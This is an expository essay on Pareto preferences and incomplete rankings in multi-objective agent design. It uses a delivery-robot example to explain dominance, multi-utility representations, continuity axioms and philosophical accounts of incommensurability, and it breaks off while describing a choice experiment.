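# Pareto Preferences in Agent Design: Several Objectives, Incomplete Rankings and Single Rewards

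## Several objectives and the pairs they leave unranked

Pareto preferences are the preferences of an agent that pursues several objectives and has no rule for trading one against another. An objective is one respect in which outcomes get a score, such as speed or safety. The agent prefers one option to another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. When one option is faster and the other safer, the agent prefers neither. The economist Vilfredo Pareto applied this idea in the 1890s to people with different interests, and engineers now apply it to a machine that has several goals. Pareto preferences fit poorly with decision theorists' usual assumption that a rational agent can rank any two options, and with designers' usual practice of giving a learning agent one reward to maximise, which ranks every pair.

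A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, and a reward is the score the agent receives after each step. Usually the reward is one number, and a policy's value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with distant rewards counting for less. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the version with several objectives, in which the reward and the policy's value are both lists with one entry per objective. Two such lists can't always be ranked the way two numbers can, because one policy may score higher than another on one objective and lower on a different one. Nobody can then tell which policy is best without further information about how to prioritise the objectives. A scalarisation function supplies that information by turning a policy's several scores into one number, in the simplest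 case by a weighted sum.

### A delivery robot

Take a robot that carries parcels through a town. Its designer cares about speed and safety, and scores each policy on both.

| Policy | What the robot does | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | drives fast and cuts corners | 10 | 2 |
| B | crawls and stops at every driveway | 2 | 10 |
| C | keeps a moderate pace | 5 | 5 |
| D | does the same as C with worn brakes | 4 | 4 |
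| A+ | does the same as A with a better map | 11 | 2 |

The numbers are utilities, so higher is better. Each column has its own unit, so a 10 for speed can't be compared with a 10 for safety. The robot normally chooses from A, B, C and D. A+ is an upgrade that isn't normally available.

One policy Pareto-dominates another when it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. C dominates D because it scores 5 on both objectives and D scores 4. A+ dominates A because it scores one point higher on speed and the same on safety. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A leads by 8 on speed and trails by 8 on safety. C is unranked against both, because A leads it by 5 on speed but trails by 3 on safety, and B leads it by 5 on safety but trails by 3 on speed. D is also unranked against A and B, so dominance ranks only one of the six pairs on the ordinary menu.

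The share of policy pairs that Pareto dominance can rank falls quickly as objectives are added. If scores were random and independent, with no ties, the chance that one of two policies dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)ⁿ for n objectives, which is one half for two objectives and 1 in 512 for ten. Real scores are rarely independent, and dominance ranks more pairs when objectives tend to rise and fall together. When many objectives conflict, though, it will probably leave most pairs unranked.

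The undominated policies, here A, B and C, form the Pareto frontier. D is excluded because C dominates it, even though D is unranked against A and B. The designer can discard D without considering the trade-off between objectives. As Roijers and colleagues point out, any scalarisation that gives a higher score for more of an objective, other things equal, will score C above D, whatever its weights. Dominance does not rank A, B and C against one another, so the robot cannot use it to choose among them.

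### Why unranked does not mean equal

The robot can prefer neither A nor B without the two being tied. An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it finds X at least as good as Y, which for the robot means that X scores at least as high on every objective. Fishburn, in a survey of utility theory from the late 1960s, distinguishes two ways of lacking a strict preference. An agent is indifferent between X and Y when it weakly prefers each to the other, and X and Y are incomparable, or unranked, when it weakly prefers neither. The robot is rarely indifferent, because indifference requires two policies with identical scores on every objective.

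The completeness axiom requires that, of any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, so no pair is left unranked. Transitivity is a separate axiom, which requires that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. The robot's preferences are transitive, because if X is at least as high as Y on each objective, and Y at least as high as Z, then X is at least as high as Z on each. They are not complete, because the robot neither prefers one of A and B to the other nor is indifferent between them.

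Now suppose, for the sake of argument, that A and B were equal in the robot's eyes.

1. The robot prefers A+ to A, since A+ is faster and no less safe.
2. If A is exactly as good as B, then by transitivity whatever beats A also beats B.
3. So the robot must prefer A+ to B.
4. But A+ scores (11, 2) and B scores (2, 10). A+ still trails by 8 on safety, and the robot has no preference between them.

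The supposition was false, and A and B are unranked. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. The improvement should be small because any improvement is enough to break a tie, while a large one might make A better than B even if the two were unranked. A second robot that added its two scores would also have no preference between A and B, since both total 12, but it would prefer A+, which totals 13, to B. The test therefore shows that A and B are tied for the second robot and unranked for the first.

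Being unranked also differs from equality in that it is not transitive. The robot does not rank A against B, or B against A+, yet it prefers A+ to A.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the test to Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Suppose the student learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. He would probably be as torn as before, so he did not rank the two options as equal. Wang also warns, in a point that applies to the robot, that two options can both be on a Pareto frontier even though any reasonable person prefers one of them, as with preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Similarly, a shopper who finds 3 apples and 4 oranges exactly as good as 1 apple and 7 oranges has ranked the two bundles as equal, although neither dominates the other. Whether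 a pair is unranked depends on the agent's preferences, which the scores alone do not determine.

By stipulation, the robot prefers one option to another exactly when the first dominates the second. This is an extreme case. If A's speed rose to 1,000 and its safety stayed at 2, the robot would still have no preference between A and B. Few people are that reluctant to trade one objective for another. Most incomplete preferences worth modelling probably rank many more pairs than dominance does but still leave some unranked.

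### Why one number per option cannot represent the ranking

A utility function u gives each option a number, and it represents an agent's preferences if the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). No utility function represents the robot's preferences. For any u, either u(A) ≥ u(B) or u(B) ≥ u(A), so the robot would have to weakly prefer A to B or B to A, and it does neither.

The proof does not depend on the details of speed and safety or on how someone picks the numbers. It applies to any agent with at least one unranked pair.

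A single number can respect the ranking in one direction. Roijers and colleagues call a scalarisation strictly monotonically increasing when it gives every dominating policy a higher number than the policy it dominates. Adding the two scores has this property. C dominates D, and their totals are 10 and 8. But the sum also puts A (12) above C (10), a preference the robot never had. Every such scalarisation preserves the comparisons the agent makes and adds others, and a person who sees only the numbers cannot tell the two apart.

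### Where the criterion and the axiom came from

Pareto wanted to show that a liberal economy serves society better than one with heavy state intervention. He first argued this in an 1894 article by adding up everyone's satisfaction. *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013) recounts that two fellow economists, Pantaleoni and Barone, objected that different people's satisfactions are different kinds of quantity and cannot be added. Pareto then revised the proof to look at each person's gain or loss separately. Collective welfare certainly rises if a change in production benefits everybody, and certainly falls if the change harms everybody. When some people gain and others lose, their changes in satisfaction cannot be added up because they have no common unit.

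The encyclopedia entry *Pareto Optimum* gives the later definition, under which an allocation of resources is optimal if any move away from it raises at least one person's satisfaction and lowers at least one other's. A society has infinitely many such allocations, and the criterion does not identify the best of them. If we replace people with objectives, these allocations correspond to the robot's frontier. The problem with units also carries over. If the designer measures safety in units half the size, every safety score doubles, and the totals for A and B, which were tied at 12, become 14 and 22, but no dominance comparison changes.

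John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) obey a few axioms, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Completeness is one of these axioms, and by the argument above it has to be. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) quote von Neumann and Morgenstern's own remark that it is "very dubious" whether assuming completeness is an appropriate or even convenient idealisation of reality.

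Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume any two alternatives are comparable. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Others also describe real life inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard that people ought to meet. Like the sum above, his utility function gives a preferred option a higher number, but a higher number need not mean a preference. Later theorists, including Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, removed this limitation by using a set of utility functions instead of one.

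The evidence that people leave some pairs of options unranked is fairly strong. Cailloux and Destercke report an experiment about a polluted beach, with one programme that cleans it completely for $750,000 a year and another that cleans it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly between the two, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing figure to make two options equally good, and the experimenters inferred a ranking from the answer. By that method only 12% favoured the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that people often have no clear preference. Anyone who holds instead that people do have a ranking, and that one of the two questions distorts it, has to say which question does so. The result is awkward for anyone who has to elicit a trade-off from a person and build it into a machine, since the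 trade-off may depend on how one asks.

### What a designer has to decide

A machine need not waver in this way, because its designer can give it a complete ranking. Whether the designer should do so depends on two questions.

One question is whether an agent may leave A and B unranked, or whether doing so harms it, for instance by letting it drift through a series of choices into something worse than it could have had. Researchers already disagree about what such a gap is. Roijers and colleagues assume that before any policy runs, someone combines its scores into one utility, even if only in their head. If that is right, the robot's pairs are unranked only because nobody has finished ranking them. Wang agrees with the many decision theorists who now think that rational preferences can have gaps, and that a gap can remain even when all the facts are known.

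Combining the objectives into a single reward ranks the pairs they leave unranked, but the designer needs weights to do it. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Even a designer who accepts this may lack the weights, for two reasons that Roijers and colleagues describe. The weights may be unknown when the agent learns, as when a transport system must balance delays against pollution credits whose price changes daily. They may also be too hard to state. It is hard for anyone to put a figure on the scenery a new train line would spoil, and harder still for a committee whose members want different things.

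In self-driving cars, Wang writes, the planner typically adds up weighted penalties for safety, comfort, progress and energy use and takes the trajectory with the lowest total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and no one claims that the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. For donated livers, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies on US registry data, recorded deaths, regional inequality and transport distance separately, and plotted the frontiers. They left the policy community to choose among the undominated policies. The chosen policy then fixes the trade-off, as the weights do in the car, and gives a single ranking of candidates for each new organ.

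## Many utility functions in place of one

Two utility functions can represent the robot's ranking, although no single one can. The first gives each policy its speed score, and the second gives each policy its safety score. The robot weakly prefers X to Y exactly when both functions score X at least as high as Y. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. Together, the two functions determine which pairs of policies the robot ranks.

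The full definition covers lotteries, since an agent seldom knows exactly what its actions will lead to. Write E_p[u] for the expected value of a utility function u under a lottery p, that is, the average of u over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A set U of utility functions represents an agent's preferences when, for any lotteries p and q:

the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

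Each function in U gives a complete ranking on its own. The agent strictly prefers p to q when at least one function ranks p above q and none ranks it below. If one function ranks p higher and another ranks q higher, the agent does not rank the pair. If U contains a single function, the definition reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Suppose the robot could toss a fair coin each morning and follow A on heads and B on tails. Its expected speed and expected safety would both be 6, halfway between 10 and 2. C scores 5 on both, so the robot prefers the coin toss to C, even though it ranks neither A nor B against C. This preference follows from judging a lottery by its expected scores. A designer who dislikes the days when the robot follows A has to build that dislike into the safety scores.

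### The theorem and its axioms

The idea is about as old as expected utility theory. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) write in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that von Neumann and Morgenstern envisaged a utility with several components but did not develop it. Aumann's 1962 theory still used a single function. Truman Bewley published perhaps the first explicit example of a multi-utility representation in 1986, and Efe Ok defined the general concept in 2002.

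Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok then proved in 2004 which preferences over lotteries have such a representation. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates their result. In essence the axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's with completeness left out:

1. The agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself, and its weak preferences are transitive.
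2. Independence: the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers αp + (1−α)r to αq + (1−α)r, for any third lottery r and any α strictly between 0 and 1. Here αp + (1−α)r is the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise.
3. Closed continuity: if one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and the agent weakly prefers each member of the first to its counterpart in the second, then it weakly prefers p to q.

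An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some set U of continuous utility functions represents them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved this for outcomes that form a compact metric space, a condition that any finite list of outcomes meets.

The theorem also has a uniqueness clause. In ordinary expected utility theory the preferences fix the utility function up to its unit and zero point, but here they fix less. Let ⟨U⟩ be the set of functions we get by multiplying the functions in U by positive numbers, adding constants, averaging the results in any proportions and including all the limits. Two sets U and V represent the same preferences only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩. For the robot, ⟨U⟩ contains every function of the form a × speed + b × safety + c in which a and b are not negative. Adding the average of speed and safety as a third objective would therefore change none of the robot's preferences,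 so an observer who knew all those preferences still could not tell how many objectives the designer had written down.

The theorem has limits, though they hardly matter for a robot with a handful of policies. Leonetti considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes and shows that a similar result holds when the set of all prizes is finite or countably infinite. For every uncountable set, he finds preferences that satisfy the corresponding axioms but have no multi-utility representation. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem avoids these counterexamples because it assumes a stronger continuity axiom. McCarthy and colleagues, who weaken continuity further and work with anything that can be mixed in proportions, were surprised to find that continuity alone did not guarantee a multi-utility representation in their setting either.

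### From objectives to ranges of weights

Option X scores at least as high as option Y on every objective exactly when X's weighted sum is at least as high as Y's for every choice of nonnegative weights. With two objectives, let w be the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on safety. If X scores at least as high as Y on both, its weighted sum is at least as high for every w from 0 to 1. Conversely, if X's sum is at least as high for every such w, then X scores at least as high on speed, because only speed counts at w = 1, and on safety, because only safety counts at w = 0. The same argument works for any number of objectives.

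So the Pareto robot behaves as if every exchange rate between speed and safety were acceptable, including the two extremes, where either speed or safety has no value. Raising A's speed to 1,000 did not make the robot prefer A to B because the extra speed adds nothing at w = 0.

Few designers would consider every weight possible. Suppose the designer cannot name an exact weight w for speed but is sure it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The robot then prefers one policy to another when the first does at least as well at every weight in the range and better at some. Only the two ends of the range need checking, because each policy's weighted sum is linear in w. The table gives the sums at the ends of this range and of a second one, from 0.55 to 0.7.

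| Policy | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.55 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| B | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, A and B remain unranked, but both now rank above C. The robot ranks five of the six pairs on its ordinary menu, where dominance ranked one. The small-improvement test shows that the remaining pair is a real gap in the ranking rather than a tie, since A+ scores 5.6 and 7.4 at the two ends of the weight range and the robot does not rank it against B either. A large enough improvement would close the gap. If A's speed rose from 10 to 14, A would tie with B at w = 0.4 and score higher at every other weight in the range, so the robot would prefer A.

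With weights from 0.55 to 0.7, A beats every other option on the menu, including B. The one unranked pair is now B and C, but this doesn't affect what the robot does as long as A is available.

A ranking can therefore be more or less incomplete. Shrinking the range of weights never reverses a preference, but it can rank pairs that were unranked, and the ranking is complete once a single weight is left. The width of the range is only a rough guide to how many pairs are unranked, because these two ranges differ in width but each leaves exactly one pair unranked.

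The two ends of a range can also serve as objectives. A robot with weights on speed from 0.4 to 0.6 has exactly the preferences of a Pareto agent whose objectives are "0.4 speed plus 0.6 safety" and "0.6 speed plus 0.4 safety", so general results about Pareto agents apply to it. The weights depend on the units of measurement, so a range centred on one half is not neutral. If the designer measured safety in units half the size, the same preferences would need weights on speed from about 0.57 to 0.75.

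### Two forms of continuity

Independence still holds without completeness. Mixing p and q, each with weight α > 0, with the same third lottery multiplies E_p[u] − E_q[u] by α for every u in U, so no difference changes sign. McCarthy and colleagues point out that independence is reasonable only when the mixing involves chance. When the mixing is physical, as with coffee, milk and sugar, few people's preferences over the proportions satisfy it.

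Continuity is harder to keep. The standard theory has two versions of it, which are equivalent for complete preferences that satisfy independence. In the closed version, the set of probabilities α at which the agent weakly prefers αp + (1−α)q to r includes its end points, and so does the set at which it weakly prefers r to the mixture. In the Archimedean version, an agent that prefers p to q should still prefer p to q when p comes with a small enough chance of getting r instead, however bad r is.

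The Pareto robot satisfies the closed form and violates the Archimedean one. Suppose three options score (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0) on speed and safety. The robot prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. A mixture that gives (1,1) with probability α and (0,0) otherwise has expected scores (α, α). For any α below 1, even if the chance of (0,0) is only one in a billion, the mixture has a lower expected speed than (1,0). The robot will not give up any speed for safety, so it does not prefer the mixture to (1,0). McCarthy and colleagues give the general case, in which the Pareto order always satisfies the closed form but satisfies the Archimedean form only when there is a single objective.

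Narrowing the range of weights to between 0.4 and 0.6 fixes this example, because (α, α) then beats (1,0) whenever α is above 0.6, but the same failure occurs elsewhere. The version of A with speed 14 beats B only narrowly, since the two are level at w = 0.4. If there is any chance of ending up with D, the fast version falls behind B at that weight.

Choosing a different range would not help, as long as it contains more than one weight. Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, proves that if preferences satisfy independence and are not completely indifferent or empty, then any two of closed continuity, Archimedean continuity and completeness imply the third. If such preferences leave some pairs unranked, they must therefore violate at least one form of continuity. David Schmeidler had proved a more general theorem in 1971, which Giarlotta and Watson (2020) restate. Transitive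 preferences on a connected space, roughly one that is all in one piece, are complete if they include at least one strict preference and are continuous in both senses.

The reason is easiest to see with lotteries. Suppose an agent satisfies independence and both forms of continuity, prefers p to q, and leaves r unranked against q. Start from p and mix in more and more of r. At first the agent prefers the mixture to q, and by the time it reaches r it does not. By the closed form there is a last mixture, m, that it still weakly prefers to q. If it strictly preferred m, the Archimedean form would allow a little more of r, and m would not be the last. So it must be indifferent between m and q. But m is made of r and of p, which is better than q. For the blend to be exactly as good as q, independence requires r to be worse than q, and then the pair was ranked after all. (If nothing beats q, one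 can first mix q and r with some other lottery that the agent does consider worse than another. By independence that leaves the pair as unranked as before, and it supplies the missing p.)

The proof needs the form of the Archimedean axiom that holds for any r. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original version is weaker and applies only when the agent already ranks r below q. McCarthy and Mikkola (2018), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, show that preferences can satisfy this weaker version and still be slightly incomplete, but only if an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. A robot that compared the speeds of equally safe policies and ranked nothing else would meet this condition. The delivery robot would not, because it ranks both A and B above a policy that scores zero on everything but does not rank A and B against each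 other.

Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, regard this as a real drawback of incomplete preferences. They derive completeness from the two forms of continuity with a weakened form of transitivity and without assuming independence. They call preferences that lack the Archimedean property "fragile". Their example is a person who prefers a for certain to b for certain and can compare nothing else, so she cannot say whether a 99.9% chance of a, with b otherwise, is better than b. They also quote Aumann, who found the two forms of continuity "equally plausible".

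The example overstates how fragile the robot's preferences are, because the person's preferences violate independence, which would require preferring the 99.9% chance. The robot's preference is fragile only when the better option ties with the other at one end of the range of weights. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, A scores higher than C at both ends, and the robot would still prefer A if it came with a one-in-six chance of D. The full Pareto relation is more prone to fragility, since dominance often involves a tie on some objective.

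A designer could keep the Archimedean form and drop the closed one by having the robot prefer X to Y only when X is strictly better on every objective. Small risks would then never remove a preference. But the original robot would no longer prefer A+ to A, because they are equally safe, which seems worse than an occasional fragile preference.

### Doubt about probabilities instead of objectives

Bewley's model has the same structure, but the agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) state the model formally in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*. The agent weakly prefers one course of action to another when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in the set.

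A second robot has only one objective, punctuality. The main road scores 9 if it is clear and 1 if it has flooded, and a back lane scores 5 either way. If the robot's probabilities for a flood range from 0.3 to 0.6, the main road's expected score ranges from 6.6 down to 4.2, so the robot can't rank the two routes. The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the weights apply to states of the world. A forecast that narrowed the probabilities to between 0.3 and 0.4 would rank the main road first, since its expected score would then be at least 5.8. No forecast would help the first robot, which could have complete information about the roads and still not rank A against B.

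The two models also lead to different behaviour. An agent of Bewley's kind ranks any two lotteries whose odds it knows, because its single utility function is enough to compare them. An agent with several utility functions leaves some of those pairs unranked, including some pairs of outcomes that are certain. McCarthy and colleagues list further models that allow both kinds of gap in the ranking.

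Changing "every" to "some" in either definition makes the agent's preferences complete, but they need not be transitive. Lehrer and Teper studied agents that weakly prefer one option to another when at least one distribution supports that preference, and they call such preferences justifiable. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, this rule ranks A at least as good as B because of w = 0.6, and B at least as good as A+ because of w = 0.4, but A is not at least as good as A+ at any weight in the range.

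In all these models, each criterion ranks every pair of options, and the agent's ranking has gaps only where criteria conflict. Recent work by Nakamura and Yanagita relaxes this assumption too. Their agent is made up of several selves, each with its own set of probabilities, so each self's ranking also has gaps. The agent weakly prefers one option to another if at least one self does.

*Beyond Scalars*, a draft by Moosavi Ramezanzadeh and Beresteanu (2025), gives each option an interval on every criterion instead of a single score. One option is at least as good as another when, on every criterion, the bottom of its interval is no lower than the top of the other's. Taken literally, this means that an option is not at least as good as itself if any of its intervals has nonzero width, so the condition works better as a rule for strict preference. It also ranks very few pairs of options. If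 the designer could measure safety only to within a point either way, C's safety would lie between 4 and 6 and D's between 3 and 5. These intervals overlap, so the robot would lose its preference for C over D, the only preference that dominance gave it on the ordinary menu.

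## What an unranked pair stands for

Suppose the robot's designer has settled on weights for speed between 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves A and B unranked, and someone asks why the designer didn't pick a single number. There are four answers the designer might give:

- One weight is correct, but nobody has found it yet.
- No exact weight is correct, because "better" is a vague word.
- Speed and safety are such different values that several weights are acceptable, even to someone who knows all the facts.
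- The robot serves several people who want different weights.

The robot's ranking is the same in all four cases, but the designer's next step depends on which case it is. Research helps only if there is something to find, and a vote makes sense only if there is more than one voter.

### A weight nobody has found

In the simplest case, the designer has a weight in mind that the robot doesn't know. Roijers and colleagues assume something close to this when they suppose that somebody always combines the scores in the end. The robot can learn this existing preference by asking the designer or watching what they do.

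Some philosophers hold a much stronger view, called epistemicism. They think that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal, and that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which of these is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites Forrester (2022) as a recent defender. *Parity versus Ignorance*, another defence, describes the ignorance as irresolvable and says that people often mention epistemicism but rarely argue for it. On this view, ranking an unranked pair would mean discovering how the two options already compare, though perhaps nobody can do so.

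The small-improvement test does not count against epistemicism. If I don't know whether A is better than B, I probably don't know whether A+ is better than B either.

The robot example also illustrates an argument for epistemicism. If A's safety stays at 2 and the weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, A is worse than B at speeds below about 7.3, unranked against B from there up to 14, and better from 14 on. Anyone who thinks the gap is real has to explain both boundaries. An epistemicist has to explain only one, which is at a speed of 10 if the true weight is 0.5, and attributes the apparent gap to our not knowing where that boundary is. I find this argument less persuasive for a robot than for human values, because the robot's designer chose both ends of the range of weights, while nobody chose them for human values.

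Wang calls epistemicism a minority position and rejects it without argument. His example of Sartre's student, who would still be torn if he could predict exactly what each choice would achieve, doesn't refute it. An epistemicist can say that the student would know all the consequences and still not know which mattered more. In practice, a designer who believes in a correct weight that nobody can find is in much the same position as one who believes there is none, because both have to choose without knowing a correct weight.

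### A vague comparison

John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the same way as "bald". Some people are borderline cases, and even an exact count of their hairs wouldn't settle whether they are bald. Similarly, when neither of two careers seems better, it is neither true nor false that the first is better, and the same goes for the second. The first is better than the second, worse or equally good, but it is indeterminate which.

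If Broome is right, more information would not settle how the pair ranks. Someone could still decide on a ranking, as a legislature does when it fixes the age at which childhood ends.

Broome argues that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist, and that since vagueness plainly exists, incommensurability does not. His argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, to which several philosophers have published counterexamples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about his conclusion. The counterexamples don't affect a simpler argument, which is that we already need vagueness to make sense of words like "bald", and if it also explains hard choices, we don't need a further and more mysterious kind of gap.

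Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl go further and argue that every comparative in natural language ranks all the things it applies to. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, reply with an imaginary society in which ancestors "stand higher" than their descendants and nothing else affects standing. Two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. Two cousins are therefore unranked, and vagueness is not the reason, because there are no borderline cases of being someone's ancestor. Pareto dominance is similar, because once the scores are fixed, one policy either scores at least as high as another on every objective or it doesn't. So vagueness cannot explain the gaps in the original robot's ranking, though it might still explain why a designer can't state an exact weight.

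### Several acceptable weights

Joseph Raz's standard example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slight improvement to the legal career would not make it seem better than the musical one. For Raz the careers are incommensurable, and reason supports choosing either. He also thinks some values depend on our refusing to compare them. Most people would be indignant if they were offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz explains this by saying that a person who is willing to put a price on companionship isn't capable of having it. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would mean that anyone who took the money was acting against reason.

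Ruth Chang argues instead, in *Hard Choices* (2017), that the options in such cases are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, could run from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The argument depends on that principle, which some philosophers reject. Parity and incomparability also leave the same gap in a ranking. The difference matters to Chang because she thinks reason can justify a choice between options that are on a par, but not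 between incomparable ones.

Hájek and Rabinowicz give a more precise account in terms of the preference orderings that it is permissible to have. One option is better than another when every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and two options are incommensurable when permissible orderings disagree about them. Each acceptable set of weights gives one such ordering. This is again the multi-utility representation, with each utility function representing a permissible ordering.

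On their account, incommensurability comes in degrees. Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable as geniuses. It is a little easier to rank Einstein above Chopin, who had less range than Bach, and easier still to rank him above Schumann. Einstein is simply a greater genius than Salieri as the film *Amadeus* portrays him. The same progression appears in the robot example. A beats B at half of the weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and A+ beats B at about 65% of them. If A's speed rose to 13, it would beat B at about 89%, and at 14 it would simply be better. The small-improvement test doesn't distinguish A from A+, but the improvement brings A closer to being better than B.

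These percentages are rough because they assume that equal stretches of the range count equally. Like the weights, they also depend on the units. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some orderings to count for more than others, and they don't treat the exact numbers as real.

They admit that they cannot conclusively rule out vagueness. A follower of Broome could adopt their whole model and treat each ordering as one way of making "better" precise. They prefer their own reading because they think people may reasonably weigh considerations differently, within limits. They devised the account for a puzzle in population ethics. Arrhenius and Stefánsson call it a step forward in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024), but argue that it avoids the puzzle's unwelcome conclusion only "at great cost".

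If several weights are acceptable, settling on one is a decision. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, we can create a new reason to choose one by committing ourselves to it. Wang agrees that people can form a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new, and he distinguishes this from tossing a coin. He thinks no existing AI agent can do it because none can revise its own objectives the way people do, though he assumes this without trying to prove it. If he is right, the designer has to make the decision or let the robot pick arbitrarily.

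### Several people sharing one agent

Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible orderings to the members of a jury. The jurors may be conflicting inclinations in one person's head, or they may be actual people. If they are people, each may have a complete ranking, and the robot can learn all of these rankings and still be left with unranked pairs. Ranking those pairs requires deciding whose weights count and for how much, which is the problem Pareto began with. That decision can be made by bargaining, by a vote or by giving someone authority.

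Closing most of the gaps by majority rule is risky, as an example from Hájek and Rabinowicz shows. In it, three people rank four policies.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Y | X | W |
| Second | X | W | Z |
| Third | W | Z | Y |
| Worst | Z | Y | X |

Two of the three people prefer X to W, two prefer Y to X, and two prefer Z to Y. An agent that followed these majorities would go from W to X to Y to Z, though all three people think Z is worse than W. With more people and more policies, the majority at each step can be as close to unanimous as you like. The same thing can happen inside one agent if the columns are three objectives and the agent prefers whatever is better on most of them. That is one reason Hájek and Rabinowicz reserve "better" for unanimity and call the weaker relation "almost better". This can't happen to the delivery robot as long as it has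 a single weight to vary, because a policy that beats another over more than half of the weight's range also beats it at the midpoint, and the midpoint gives a consistent ranking.

Options can be incommensurable even when nobody disagrees about them. Wang imagines a panel of ethicists who all agree, with certainty, that no single set of weights is correct. The panel would still find the choice hard, even with no disagreement to settle and nothing left to learn.

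### Undominated pairs that people do rank

All four answers assume that the designer has thought about the trade-off and still has a range of weights. The original robot, which prefers one option to another only when the first dominates the second, leaves more pairs unranked than this designer does. It might choose C, which a designer with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 considers worse than both A and B.

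Wang distinguishes undominated options from incommensurable ones because an algorithm that returns the Pareto frontier does not separate hard choices from other cases. These include ties, as when his shopper chooses between two bundles of fruit, and obvious preferences, such as preventing the Holocaust over having a piece of cake.

A reader who finds the cake example's list of objectives silly might score both options on human wellbeing alone, which would rank preventing the Holocaust first. Whoever computes that score still has to weigh the pleasure of cake against murder, so the trade-off is now made within the objective.

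A better reply is to exclude extreme weights. If preventing the atrocity scores 1,000,000 on lives and 0 on pleasure, and the cake scores 0 on lives and 1 on pleasure, the cake ranks higher only when the weight on lives is below about one in a million. A designer who rules out only those weights recovers the obvious preference for preventing the atrocity.

A range of weights doesn't work for ties. Wang's shopper could swap 2 apples for 3 oranges and be no better or worse off. If each fruit has a fixed worth, the weight on apples has to be exactly 0.6. With any range of weights around 0.6, however narrow, the bundles would be unranked instead of equal. So a range can represent obvious preferences and pairs that really are unranked, but it also makes many ties unranked.

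Wang also claims that no later step in multi-objective optimisation can tell these cases apart. That seems true of common practice, since the usual next step is a single weighted sum, which ranks everything. But the claim is too strong for optimisation in general, because a set of weighted sums that must all agree identifies gaps, and Wang himself later sketches an agent built this way.

The best defence of bare dominance is that it works as a first filter, which is how Wang says engineers mostly use it. The designer can discard D whether the right weight is unknown, vague, one of many, or in dispute between customers. Dominance leaves out many of the designer's preferences, but it shouldn't add any the designer would reject.

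That is true only if the list of objectives is complete. Suppose C's new brakes squeal and the residents hate the noise. The robot discards D, which some residents would have preferred, because nobody scored noise. If the designer adds quietness as a third objective, C no longer dominates D, and the filter removes nothing. A longer list makes the filter less likely to discard an option that people would prefer, but the filter also removes fewer options.

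### What people's choices show

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, offer some of the most detailed evidence that people can't rank everything, which would mean that a designer can't treat every missing ranking as something still to be learned. They reanalysed an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which 154 people each made 50 choices. For each choice, a subject divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. The prices of the accounts changed from round to round. One account had a one-in-three chance of paying, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in unknown proportions.

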